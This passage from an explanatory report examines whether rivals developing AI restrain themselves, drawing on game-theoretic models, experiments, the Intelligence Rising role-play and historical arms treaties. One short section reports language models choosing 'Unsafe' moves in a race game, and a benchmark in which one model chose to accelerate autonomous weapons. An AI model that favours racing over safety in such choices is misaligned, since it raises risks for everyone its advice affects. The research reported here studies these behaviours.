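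The ceiling can still be dangerously high. In one example, the firms compete for shares of a prize, the prize is worth more to a firm the more capable that firm is, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially. If both firms always got equal shares, they would stop after about 1.0 time units, when the chance of a disaster would have reached 22%. If a lead of one unit instead secures 73% of the prize, the ceiling rises to about 3.5. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, the selfish, perfectly informed firms both stop there, but by then the chance that a disaster has happened is 78%.

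If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium a disaster is certain. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and it still faces the danger the rival creates. If firms learn sooner, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer that the other stop first.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, and at high levels two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. This version assumes that the danger is already high enough for each firm to want to stop if the other does, so the firms race only because of what they believe about each other.

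A modest improvement in how quickly firms detect whether a rival has stopped could be worse than none. At intermediate levels of trust, a firm that will soon find out may prefer to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster detection solves this problem because a firm that stops can count on a prompt response. The model that shows this harmful effect assumes that firms cannot restart after stopping. If they can restart, stopping first is less risky.

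### What the models imply about motives

The two papers show that selfish firms can restrain themselves, but probably won't when the danger is low. In that case, only concern for people outside the firms, or a law that makes firms take account of them, would lead to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if firms count some of the wider losses from a disaster. The worked example shows roughly how much of those losses they would need to count.

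Suppose a firm counts the harm the disaster does to outsiders as a loss of *K* times its own profit per time unit. At a hazard of 0.3, racing together is then worth (1 − 0.3*K*)/2.3 to the firm, which falls to 0.4 when *K* is about 0.27. If the real harm to outsiders were 100 times that profit, the firm would only need to weight that harm at about 0.3%. A very slight concern for outsiders could therefore change the outcome, and losing that concern could change it back. At a hazard of 0.1, *K* would have to be 1.6, about six times as large.

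In the middle range, principle might help by giving each firm confidence that the other will hold back. But a firm committed to pacing whatever its rival does cannot deter the rival from racing. The rival's profits would grow at 1.5 minus the hazard if it raced alone and at 0.5 if it paced, so at a hazard of 0.7 it would race. Restraint in this range requires firms that prefer to pace but are willing to race if the other does. An unconditional commitment to pace is safe only when the hazard is at least 1, because the danger alone is then enough to deter the rival.

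A decline in principle should matter much less at high hazards than at low or moderate ones, because fear for their own profits can keep both firms on the threshold when the hazard is high. But this depends on the hazard that firms perceive, and the model assumes that both know exactly where the threshold is and how large the hazard is. If the true hazard were 1.2 and both firms believed it was 0.3, they would race. A principled firm that made the same mistake might race too, so better evidence about the hazard could restrain firms more than better motives would.

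The model's results also depend a good deal on the assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed. Firms do much of the safety research themselves. A slowdown could free staff to do more of it, which would make pacing more attractive than it is in the model, or deprive them of the advanced systems they need to study, which would make pacing less attractive.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also models only two firms. A third firm that ignored the arrangement could pass the threshold by itself and expose the other two to the danger. In the model, a lead raises profits but never lets one firm eliminate the other. If a firm could win the race outright with a short sprint, the threat of racing later would not deter it. This omission is probably more serious for governments that fear permanent domination than for firms that fear losing customers.

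### Cooperation that speeds up development

Cooperation benefits the parties to it but can harm everyone else. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, the firms can take turns racing if *α* is larger than the discount rate and the hazard combined, and the hazard is in the middle range. Each firm waits while the other races because it expects a valuable turn of its own, and both earn more than they would by pacing. But the first turn immediately carries the leader past the safety threshold, creating a danger that pacing would have avoided.

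Cooperation can also make a dangerous system arrive sooner. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) considers AI companies that share computing power, data or technical discoveries. In its model, the value of each company's AI project changes randomly over time, and a company deploys its system when the value is high enough that the company would rather be first than second. A joint project immediately raises the value of both companies' systems, which brings deployment closer and leaves less time for safety research.

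Suppose, using invented numbers, that deployment costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster costs each company 10, and the company that comes second gets 20% of the value. Deploying first is better than coming second once the value is above about 2.08, but it brings an expected profit only above about 4.69. Two companies with projects worth 1.8 each would therefore both wait for the time being. If they cooperate and the deal adds 20% to the value of both projects, each is worth 2.16, and both companies want to deploy at once. The first to deploy has an expected loss of about 1.62, but goes ahead because coming second would mean an expected loss of about 1.65.

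Kapelko proposes a voluntary broker that would arrange such deals, charge a fee equal to the extra expected damage (a Pigouvian tax) and spend the money on safety research. Companies would use the broker because finding and policing suitable deals on their own would cost more. Once the broker had introduced them, two companies could avoid the fee by dealing directly, but the broker would exclude them from future deals if it found out. As with a grim trigger, this threat works only if the companies are patient enough to value future deals, the broker can detect direct dealing, and it would carry out the exclusion.

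The proposal is purely theoretical. Setting the fee would require estimates of the damage and of how much sooner it would occur, and there are no accepted measures of either. Kapelko also doubts that the American and Chinese governments would take part, since export controls already rule out most joint projects between them. The scheme can also backfire if the safety research it pays for makes AI more capable. In the simpler version of the model, once this leakage passes a critical level, safety cannot catch up before deployment, however many deals are made. In a stricter version, too many deals make matters worse if there is any leakage at all.

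## Experiments and role-play exercises

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models know how large the danger is and respond in whatever way maximizes their profits, but real people may not. Experimenters can put volunteers into a similar contest, pay them according to the result, and see whether they hold back. In one recent experiment, volunteers race but face no risk of a common disaster. Older experiments about climate change include that risk, though they don't involve a race.

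### A race between online players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and told them they were rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Two Safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

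The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, and a winner's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Losers kept their points regardless of their choices.

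The next table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds. Each figure is the number of points a player can expect.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher levels, both players do far better if both stay Safe than if both always choose Unsafe. But a player can win by half a step by choosing Unsafe in just one round, which adds little risk. The temptation is much like the one in a prisoner's dilemma, although each player can see the other's last choice and respond.

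Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from presenting a chance pattern as a prediction. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected choices in the race to depend on a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured by offering a choice of six gambles. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

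After seeing these results, the researchers added the version with a 10% maximum, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But the players in this version took part later than the others, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version, so the groups differed in more than their level of risk. In regressions that control for nationality, the effect of the risk level is not statistically significant.

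### Copying the rival and falling behind

The paper's main findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. They examined 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on, using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a choice vary with the circumstances. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (a coefficient of 0.607). That difference would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

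This looks like the conditional behaviour that can sustain restraint in repeated games. But some pairs may have settled into an Unsafe pattern early, so each player's last move predicts the other's next one without causing it. The preregistered regression allows for lasting differences between pairs. Its coefficient falls to 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times as high, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as effects of one move on the next.

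The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for each step the player was behind. This result is barely significant when the regression includes the player's first move in the race (p = 0.048) and not significant when it doesn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

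The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Unsafe always earned more points in the round, and only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose risked nothing by choosing it.

This feature separates the experiment from most models of AI races. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds, a player who does the same can expect about 7 points. A player who chooses Safe just once will lose the race by half a step but keep 16.6 points for certain. Coming second therefore avoids the danger, whereas in a shared disaster it would not protect the player. The experiment tests whether people will risk their own winnings to get ahead, but not whether fear of a shared catastrophe would make them hold back.

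Fernández Domingos and Han also compared the players with a mathematical model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. In the model's standard version, the winning strategy at a maximum risk of 10% is to always choose Unsafe. At 60% it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The players' behaviour changed much less between risk levels. The model came close to their choices only when the researchers assumed that success had very little influence on which strategies spread.

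### Groups that face a common disaster

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment on group cooperation. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design and repeats part of it. Each group had six people, who received €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not contributed, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

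Each player's fair share of the target was €20. The table compares what each player could expect if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of catastrophe if the group fails | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

Selfish players had no reason to pay when the chance of catastrophe was 10%, and at 50% paying gained them nothing on average. At 90%, paying made sense only if they trusted the others to pay too. If the other five had each paid €20, the sixth player would keep €20 by doing the same, but could expect only €4 by refusing. One player alone could not reach the target even by giving everything.

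Most groups failed to reach the target. Even when the chance of catastrophe was 90%, only about half succeeded. The others failed to coordinate, although players could see everyone's contributions after each round and no rival gained from a player's restraint. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that contributions rose when the risk was high, but that most groups narrowly missed the target. This was the worst way to fail, since the players had contributed most of what was needed and still faced the catastrophe.

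These results support the models' prediction that a greater common danger makes restraint out of self-interest easier. They also suggest that danger alone is not enough, because many groups failed at a risk level where success would have left every member five times better off than if nobody had paid. Players' motives in this game were probably mixed, since those who cared about the climate may have wanted the advertisement to appear.

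In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better in a similar game when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even if the members came from different cultures. The messages did not sway players who were determined to leave the contributing to others, but they helped the more generous players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind. This seems to be the main way goodwill helped.

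Unequal resources also make cooperation harder. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players started with between €20 and €60 and divided the effort unfairly. Nuclear powers with arsenals of very different sizes similarly argue about who should cut first.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski and colleagues told players how much they needed to raise. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have studied what happens when players are unsure of this threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes such experiments. Groups that know the threshold for certain can coordinate well enough to stay on the safe side of it. When the threshold is uncertain, cooperation collapses and catastrophe is almost guaranteed, though players still contribute more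 than they do when there is no threshold.

In Milinski's game, even an entirely selfish player would contribute in some situations. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90%, the fund is at €118 of its €120 target in the last round, and one player has €20 left. If nobody contributes, the group misses the target and the player can expect to keep €2. If the player gives €2, the group reaches the target and the player keeps €18 for certain.

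Now suppose that the target could lie anywhere between €90 and €150 with equal probability, that the fund stands at €120, and that all six players have €20 left. Each can expect to keep €11. If one of them gives another €2, the chance of having reached the target rises only from 50% to about 53%. That player's expected money falls by €0.56 to €10.44, while each of the other five gains €0.60, so the group gains €2.44 in total. Uncertainty about the target has turned a trust game into something much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, even though the danger is as great as before and the players are no more selfish.

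This matters for AI because Fudenberg and Koh's selfish firms can stop at the safety threshold only if they know where it is. If a laboratory thinks its next system is only slightly more likely than the last to cross a dangerous line, it may see the extra risk as too small to justify giving up the profit. Its rivals may reason the same way. The climate experiments suggest that measuring the danger more accurately could encourage restraint more than stronger warnings about how bad the disaster would be.

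In the climate games, a player can save money by letting others pay but cannot gain a lasting advantage over them. A laboratory that stops at a dangerous threshold may have to give up both profit and its chance of winning the race, so restraint could be harder in practice than in these games.

### Concern for people in other countries

Experiments can measure something like *w*, the weight given to a rival's people, by offering individuals real choices that affect compatriots and foreigners.

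*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 18,411 people each played a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own country, partners from other countries, and partners whose nationality they did not know. People cooperated more with compatriots, to a similar degree across the 42 nations. This bias did not depend on how culturally distant the foreign partner's country was, or on whether others could see the choice.

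If people's bias toward their own country is much the same everywhere, it is a poor explanation for why some powerful states cooperate more than others. The bias also shows that governments are not alone in preferring their own country. But Romano and colleagues measured it at only one point in time, so their results cannot show whether it has grown.

People also differ in how much they identify with the world as a whole. Nancy Buchan and colleagues studied this in papers published in 2009 and 2011, using a game in which people could give to a worldwide fund. *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* describes one such experiment with adults in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Each participant divided 10 tokens, each worth the local equivalent of 50 US cents, among envelopes labelled Personal, Local and World.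 Participants kept the Personal tokens, while the other two envelopes funded benefits shared with people nearby or with people in other countries as well. Participants with more exposure to globalisation cooperated more, partly because of their sense of social identity.

Using data from the same six countries, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023) found in *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* that people who identified with all of humanity supported local and national goals no less strongly than global ones. This counts against the common worry that people who care about humanity must care less about their own country. It also suggests that a government acting on cosmopolitan principle may sacrifice less of its own citizens' interests than feared, at least when national and global goals do not conflict. In a technology race they may conflict, because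 restraint could let a foreign rival win.

*Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* also offers evidence that a global outlook can overcome the preference for compatriots. The evidence comes from online experiments with 11,063 people in the United States and five Asian locations. Each experiment had two stages a few months apart, and fewer than a third of participants returned for the second. Those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

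### Cooperation can fall without a change in motives

People may cooperate less globally when they can also cooperate in a smaller group. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* tested this with 1,401 people recruited online, who played a repeated game in which a group had to reach a target before its members received any benefit. Players cooperated less at the global level when they also had the option of cooperating in a local group, but larger rewards for global cooperation offset this drop.

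The experimenters caused this decline just by adding an attractive local alternative, and reversed it by appealing to players' interests. Similarly, governments that form partnerships with their allies may spend less effort on global agreements without caring any less about the rest of the world.

Players' sense of belonging to a group also affected how much they cooperated with it, and cooperating in turn changed their sense of belonging. If states work in the same way, narrower motives could be both a cause and a result of weaker cooperation. For example, a government might leave a treaty over a quarrel about money, then come to see its former partners as outsiders.

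But experimenters have found it easier to change the options and payoffs than to change what people care about. Buchan and colleagues observed that some participants identified with the world, but they could not assign that identity at random. People with a global identity may differ in other ways that affect how much they give, such as education or trust in strangers. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* also notes that there is much less experimental evidence on global cooperation than on cooperation within a single group.

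### Language models in the same race

Some researchers now use language models, AI systems that produce text, as players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race between companies with such models, after first testing whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out a player's position from the record of moves only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model may therefore make moves that look sensible without working out what they will lead to.

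Seven other models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds, from 17% of moves for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Human players chose it in 56% of moves. GPT-5.4-nano came close, at 54%, but its pattern of moves still differed from theirs. People's choices varied much more from person to person than most models' choices did from race to race.

*GT-HarmBench* found similar disagreement in a scenario about autonomous weapons, where Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Such results may matter if governments start asking AI systems for strategic advice, but they are poor evidence of what governments would do on their own.

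### Role-play in Intelligence Rising

Role-play exercises are less controlled than experiments but more realistic. Players can negotiate, spy, break promises and make moves that the designers did not foresee. Researchers in Britain began developing one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three main facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

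Two of the four teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn represents two years. In each turn, every team chooses two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among AI projects. The teams commit to these choices before they know what the others have done, and they may keep them secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice, and tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

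The most advanced technology in the game is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must pass a safety check that involves a dice roll. Several teams often reach this point in the same turn, and if any of their systems is unsafe, the game usually ends badly for everyone.

Cooperation in these games was difficult and usually needed a government to impose it. Teams tended to split into national blocs, American companies siding with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. Companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own research. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leading one to stop it from deploying its system.

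Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating easier or harder depending on how much effort the parties had put into verification. At least one party usually cheated, and it was a team with substantial research resources.

Games with good endings almost always involved coordination between competitors. The most promising agreements began early, after years of building trust, and included strong verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that rivals need a guarantee of their independence, because a state that expects the winner to dominate it may see an attack as its only defence. This fits the models in which restraint is easier when winning brings less advantage.

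In almost every game, facilitators gave teams the option to delay deployment over safety concerns, but no team ever took it. Yet many players came from backgrounds where people take those concerns seriously, and five of the games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI risk. The players' roles seem to have influenced their choices more than their personal beliefs did. If so, putting more principled people in charge of the same race might change less than one would hope. But the players knew that nobody would die if they lost, and they may have found it more fun to end a long game with a gamble than with a delay.

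### How far the rules produced the result

The designers of Intelligence Rising built some of these outcomes into the game. They made AI advance faster than they expected, and they let companies outpace governments unless governments acted early. Separate victory conditions encourage teams to compete, and secret actions make cheating easy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum (one team's gain is another's loss). Katzke and Futerman dispute that assumption.

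The evidence is also informal. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, and wrote about what they remembered. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. For example, they did not run matched games with and without verification, so they could not measure its effect. The exercise was mainly meant to teach its players about AI risk.

Most of the players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The finding that China behaved more consistently than the United States may therefore reflect how these players imagined China more than how China actually behaves. The same caution applies to the finding that agreements suffered when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, since even American players had trouble switching from one party's president to the other's.

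Since 2023, a newer version of Intelligence Rising has included a set of policies for governing advanced AI that teams can adopt. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games played with this version out of their study. Comparing them with the earlier games could help show whether teams failed to cooperate because they did not want to or because they could not think of a workable agreement in time.

### From players to governments and boards

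Applying the numbers from any of these studies directly to states or companies would be a mistake. Players in the online race competed anonymously for a £2 prize, and no experimenter can make them fear extinction or conquest. A government that chose badly could lose a war, which might make it more careful than the players or more afraid of trusting its rival.

Governments and companies also have tools that the players lacked. They can hire experts to estimate a threshold, negotiate for years, inspect each other's facilities and link one agreement to another. Each group in Milinski's game consisted of six strangers who had only ten rounds and could not make binding promises. Half the groups failed, but this does not mean that governments must do worse, even though their problems are harder. The players did not, however, have to win elections or justify their choices to investors.

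Participants who gambled and failed lost their own winnings, whereas company directors can lose their shareholders' money and still keep much of their own. Heads of government and company directors may also be more competitive than the average online volunteer, but none of these studies recruited them.

The direction of an experimental effect is more likely than its size to carry over to real states and firms, especially when the effect follows from the incentives. For example, uncertainty about a threshold weakens the case for paying to avoid crossing it, for both students and finance ministers. A habit of playing Unsafe after a rival does might carry over less well, since a government can investigate what its rival did and why before it responds.

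A more direct test of the common claim would add a shared disaster to the race game and, as in Romano and colleagues' study, have people play with compatriots or foreigners. The result would match the models if players raced more against foreigners when the danger was low but held back equally with everyone when it was high. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future versions should also test monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

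Role-play is better for finding problems than for estimating how often they will occur. Players in Intelligence Rising often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their most advanced system, which made years of careful progress worthless. A diplomat drafting a limit on AI could use that experience to ask whether the agreement would hold after a theft, though no one can estimate the likelihood of a theft from 43 games.

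## Past technologies: where rivals held back and where they did not

Governments have faced choices similar to those of volunteers in experiments, but with their fleets, cities and citizens' health at stake instead of a few pounds. This section compares five cases, from the battleship treaty of 1922 to the ozone treaty of 1987, by how hostile the parties were, whether they shared any principles, what each stood to gain, whether anyone could check compliance, and what happened.

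### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. Japan was spending about a third of its budget on its navy. The three had fought on the same side, and Britain and Japan were still formal allies, but American and Japanese admirals were planning for war with each other. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap more than 60 large warships, built or unfinished, totalling nearly 1.9 million tons.

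The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries also agreed, with a few exceptions, to build no new battleships for ten years.

The governments that signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 hardly needed shared principles to accept its limits. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, thought his country would lose a building race against a much richer one, so a treaty that held the American fleet to five thirds of Japan's was better for Japan than no treaty. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese government's telegrams and knew it would accept this ratio. No inspectors enforced the limits, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Cheating was mostly over details, such as Japanese and Italian cruisers that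 were heavier than their governments declared.

The competition moved to cruisers, smaller warships that the treaty limited in size but not in number. A conference in 1927 failed to cap their number because Britain and the United States, the friendliest of the rivals, could not agree on what each needed. They did not agree on a limit until 1930. Navies also converted unfinished battleships into aircraft carriers, which proved more important than battleships in the next war.

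Japanese officers who had always resented the ratio gained influence after 1930. That year, an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had accepted the new limits against the navy's wishes. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired two years later.

Historians disagree about how useful the interwar naval limits were. Robert Kaufman, in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), argues that they left the democracies weaker against Japan. Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) is more favourable, and credits the Washington agreements with reducing tension because they came with a political settlement in the Pacific. The Washington naval treaty saved a good deal of money for more than a decade, but it could not last once the Japanese government wanted to expand.

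### Atomic energy, 1946

The most ambitious attempt to prevent a technology race began in 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the secret atomic bomb project and to negotiate international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how this idea became American policy within two years.

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal proposed a UN authority that would own all uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The committee's advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not think inspection alone would be enough. They wanted to spread the authority's plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

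President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, and Baruch changed the plan. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. His version also began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until a later stage. If the process broke down early, the United States would have learned a great deal about Soviet resources while giving up very little.

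Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, and Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later. Gromyko proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing bombs, which only the United States had, within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

Each government asked the other to give up its main advantage first, which was the bomb for the Americans and secrecy for the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to keep negotiating.

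Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming a mortal threat to Stalin. That autumn the Soviet position seemed to soften. Foreign Minister Molotov suggested permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved on 9 November, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its nuclear monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

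On 31 December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention effectively ended the plan.

The two countries had been allies 16 months earlier, and many of the plan's supporters sincerely wanted to protect humanity. But the people in charge did not fear an arms race enough. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, wrote in 1948 that Russians used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year. Stalin seems to have believed that he could catch up, or compensate with a larger army. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

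OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, adds that American troops were going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so Washington was unwilling to give up the atomic bomb, which offset the Soviet advantage in troops. Washington's fear was reasonable, and more courteous negotiations would not have removed it.

Historians differ over Baruch's motives. He may have wanted to protect the United States against Soviet cheating, to keep private firms in the industry, or to put his own name on the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute to Shane Maddock the harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. Historians also disagree about whether the discovery of Soviet atomic spying did much to damage American trust.

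Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Clearer policymaking would probably not have saved it. They think the plan might have had a chance if Stalin had died in 1945, if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong, or if leaders had looked further ahead.

### Nuclear tests and missiles, 1963 to 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to much more when they were open enemies, partly because checking became easier. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other photograph its military sites from the air, which Time lists after Baruch's plan among the early inspection schemes. The Soviet Union refused. But from August 1960 American satellites took such photographs without permission, and Soviet satellites soon did the same. Neither government could prevent this, so a treaty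 that relied on satellites didn't require either country to open its territory.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed Kennedy and Khrushchev how easily they could stumble into nuclear war. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

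The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, largely because the governments negotiating it could not agree on inspection. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive material that other countries can detect, but seismologists could mistake a small underground explosion for an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered no more than three. The governments therefore banned roughly the tests they could detect from outside. They then moved their testing underground, and the United States carried out well over half of all its tests after signing the treaty. France and China, which did not sign, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

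The Cuban missile crisis is not the only explanation for the test ban. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had been growing for years. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the ban as part of a wider settlement that kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and other historians stress President Kennedy's hope of hindering China's efforts to build a bomb. Although the crisis contributed to restraint in testing, it also encouraged Soviet leaders to join a missile race and build many more missiles, because they had backed down partly out of military weakness.

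By the early 1970s the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal, which was one of the conditions missing in 1946. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, less than three weeks after Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships used. One limited each side to two sites for defence against ballistic missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The other froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

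Each side had purely selfish reasons to limit missile defences. If one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles, and both would spend heavily without either gaining an advantage. The defences of the time were also expensive and unreliable, so neither side gave up much by limiting them. Both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance.

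But the freeze covered launchers, not warheads. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. John Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) argues that the Nixon administration saw the talks partly as a way to restrain the Soviet build-up while the United States exploited its better technology.

Verification caught a serious breach in 1983, when American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation, admitted it in 1989 and then took the radar down. The two governments also cooperated to prevent accidents. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022), the United States developed locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authority,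 and shared the technology with the Soviet Union.

The deepest cuts in nuclear weapons came when hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union was fading. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The first START treaty, in 1991, limited each to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. The series of treaties ended when New START lapsed in 2026.

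Historians credit these cuts variously to American military pressure, the weak Soviet economy and Mikhail Gorbachev's own convictions. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that Soviet and Western scientists who had worked together for decades played an important role in persuading Soviet leaders to show restraint. Of the five cases, this one offers the strongest evidence that ideas had influence, because Gorbachev accepted the foreign inspectors whom earlier Soviet leaders had refused. But the weak economy also gave him good reason to want a cheaper foreign policy.

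### Biological weapons, 1972

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, six weeks before the missile agreements. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country might have a veto.

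Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. He could do so because the United States had nuclear weapons, and his advisers doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle. They also had reason to fear that cheap biological weapons would help weaker countries more than the United States. Trager similarly argues that checking compliance with the convention seemed less important to some powerful states because they thought biological weapons less effective than the alternatives. The later convention on chemical weapons has a monitoring system because armies took those weapons more seriously.

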